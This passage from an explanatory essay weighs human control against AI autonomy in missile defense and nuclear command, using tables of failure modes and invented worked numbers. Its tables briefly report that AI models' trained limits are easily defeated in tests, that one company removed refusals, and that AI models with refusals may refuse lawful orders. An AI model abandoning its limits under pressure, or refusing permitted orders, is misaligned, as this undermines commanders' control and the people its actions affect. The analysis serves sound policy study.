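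| Lock outside the AI's reach | Unauthorized action | No action, if the code does not arrive | Long use with human crews, none public with AI |
| Limits trained into the model | Some unlawful or forged orders carried out | Refusal of lawful orders | Tests show that public models' limits give way easily |
| Hold fire when contact is lost | Unauthorized action | Defeat by jamming or by killing the leaders | Mostly reasoning, with few public cases |
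| Continue or fire when contact is lost | Failure to retaliate | Attacks that nobody can recall | Conflicting Soviet accounts, some use in Ukraine |
| Narrow, expiring permission | Action outside the limits | No action in unforeseen cases | No trials of Devitt's directives, and a poor medical record |
| Refusals kept | Some unlawful or forged orders carried out | Refusal of lawful orders | Measured on public models, not in operations |
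| Refusals narrowed | Refusal of lawful orders | Abuses missing from the list | Little |
| Refusals removed | Refusal of lawful orders | Unlawful or forged orders carried out | One company's tests show that removal is possible |
| One model throughout | Failure in only part of the force | The whole force failing together | Strong by analogy with identical software |
| A different model in each group of units | The whole force failing together | Failure in at least one group | Arithmetic, but models share many errors |

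### What improves both sides, and what it costs

Independent checks combined by vote reduce both failures, as long as they draw on different evidence, such as an infrared satellite and a ground radar. This requires a second set of equipment, separate development and testing, and time to compare the results.

Better communications help a genuine order arrive and let a commander recall a mistaken one. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that drones that can stay in the air for long periods could relay messages if an enemy destroyed satellites, and that networks could repair themselves after jamming or an attack. They describe many such benefits as speculative. New links also cost money and give hackers more places to enter.

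A simple improvement is to have a warning system display what it measured. Petrov's screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike", though the satellites had detected only a flash of light. The study suggests that displaying the measurement would be less likely to mislead the operator. But the operator then has to interpret it, which uses up some of the time available.

More time to decide is probably the most valuable improvement, because it makes every other check more useful. A state gains time mainly by making its nuclear forces hard to destroy. If its submarines will survive a first strike, it can wait until it is sure an attack is real, since missing a warning would do it much less harm. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect states that are confident their forces would survive to rely less on automation, and states that fear losing them to take more risks with it. They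 report that Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm, fearing that a sudden strike could destroy their forces. Submarines are expensive, however, and an opponent may respond with better ways to find them.

Some apparent improvements reduce the risk of one failure but raise the risk of the other. Bombers without crews could stay in the air for several days, compared with about 40 hours at most for a crewed B-2, and would be harder to destroy on the ground. Leaders would gain time, but nobody on board would have physical control of the nuclear weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who ran the US bomber and land-based missile forces, said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

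### A missile defense with 90 seconds

Michael has repeatedly argued for autonomous weapons, including in his dispute with Anthropic, using a hypothetical in which a Chinese hypersonic missile is heading for the United States. As he told All-In, the defenders have 90 seconds to hit it from space before it separates and releases decoys, after which they can't tell which object carries the warhead. Michael said that a person could not react quickly enough and might not be able to pick out the target by eye.

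Some of those 90 seconds are gone before anyone can decide. Suppose the system needs 20 seconds to detect and classify the missile, and the interceptor needs 40 seconds to reach it. The operator has 30 seconds. Suppose also that:

- the operator reaches a decision within 30 seconds in 60 percent of alarms;
- an operator who decides in time supports firing in 95 percent of real attacks, and also in half of false alarms, because the screen looks much the same;
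- under advance permission, the system fires without asking if the alarm meets written conditions, such as agreement between two kinds of sensor and no announced space launch on that path;
- 90 percent of real attacks meet these conditions, and 20 percent of false alarms do.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the arrangements differ.

| Arrangement | Fires when the alarm is true | Fires when the alarm is false |
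|---|---|---|
| Required approval | 57 percent | 30 percent |
| Power to stop | 97 percent | 70 percent |
| Advance permission | 90 percent | 20 percent |
| Advance permission, with power to stop | 87 percent | 14 percent |

A system that requires the operator's approval misses 43 percent of real attacks, mostly because the operator runs out of time. A system that fires unless the operator stops it misses very few, but it fires in most false alarms. If the operator had five seconds instead of 30, the system that requires approval would almost never fire, and the operator would almost never manage to stop the other one. If nobody has time to use the power to stop, the commander has in effect given unconditional permission in advance, and may not realize it.

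Advance permission does well here only because the assumed conditions add a check that the operator lacks. An enemy who learned the conditions could choose an attack that didn't meet them. If one condition required the country to be on alert already, the system would fail against a surprise attack. If the conditions were loose, it would fire at nearly every false alarm. Whoever wrote an advance control directive would have to settle these points beforehand and put a commander's name to them. An army can also rewrite its own directive overnight, but it needs a supplier's agreement to change a contract.

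Michael called autonomous interception "a pretty low risk thing" because it happens in space and targets something that is attacking. The risk is low if a faulty sensor causes a false alarm, which wastes one interceptor. It is higher if the system mistakes another country's satellite launch for a missile. The Patriot shootdowns show that defensive weapons can kill friendly forces. Michael mentioned a recent case in which Kuwait mistakenly hit an American aircraft, though he thought better technology could prevent such errors.

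To see how much the harm of a wrong shot matters, suppose there are 100 false alarms for every real attack, and that failing to stop a real missile does 1,000 units of harm. The table gives the combined expected harm from one real attack and 100 false alarms.

| Harm from one wrong shot | Required approval | Power to stop | Advance permission | Never firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a wasted interceptor) | 460 | 100 | 120 | 1,000 |
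| 100 (another country's rocket destroyed) | 3,430 | 7,030 | 2,100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 (as bad as a missed missile) | 30,430 | 70,030 | 20,100 | 1,000 |

When a wrong shot only wastes an interceptor, advance permission and the power to stop both do far better than required approval, and Michael's argument holds. Advance permission remains better than never firing if a wrong shot does less than about 45 units of harm. Above that, the defense does more harm than good unless its designers can reduce the number of wrong shots.

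### Why a nuclear missile needs a different balance

A nuclear missile launched on a false alarm kills people on the other side and invites retaliation, so it belongs in the last row of the table or beyond it. There, all three ways of firing on the alarm do at least 20 times as much expected harm as not firing. Requiring an operator's approval would not solve this problem, because an operator with 30 seconds and a misleading screen would still approve too many launches on false alarms.

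The two weapons also differ in how much they lose by waiting. An interceptor that holds its fire for 90 seconds loses its chance to stop the incoming missile. A retaliatory nuclear force that can survive an attack loses much less, because it can fire hours later, when its leaders know whether the attack was real. The 1,000 units for never firing on the alarm therefore overstate the harm of waiting for such a force. The ability to wait is the main reason to prefer a survivable force to a fast one.

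If one layer of defenses fails to stop a missile, another may be able to try. Michael told All-In that the United States would need ground-based defenses as well as space-based ones. With a second layer in place, the first can be set to require better evidence before it fires, but the second would face the missile after the decoys had separated.

Feaver and Geers made a similar distinction between defensive and offensive weapons when they judged Eisenhower's advance permissions, but the air defense missiles of that time carried nuclear warheads. The case for letting AI fire first is much stronger for an interceptor that destroys its target by collision or with a conventional explosive.

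A state might still want to automate its nuclear response as a threat, so that an enemy would expect retaliation even if nobody remained to order it. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would work well, because an automatic rule is software and is hard to show to an enemy before a war. They compare the state to a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out his steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window. He can no longer turn, but he hasn't persuaded the other driver to turn either.

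An interceptor that fires quickly and reliably might protect American cities but also give a rival a reason to hand more of its own nuclear force to machines. Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defenses, which Russian leaders fear could stop whatever missiles survived an American first strike.
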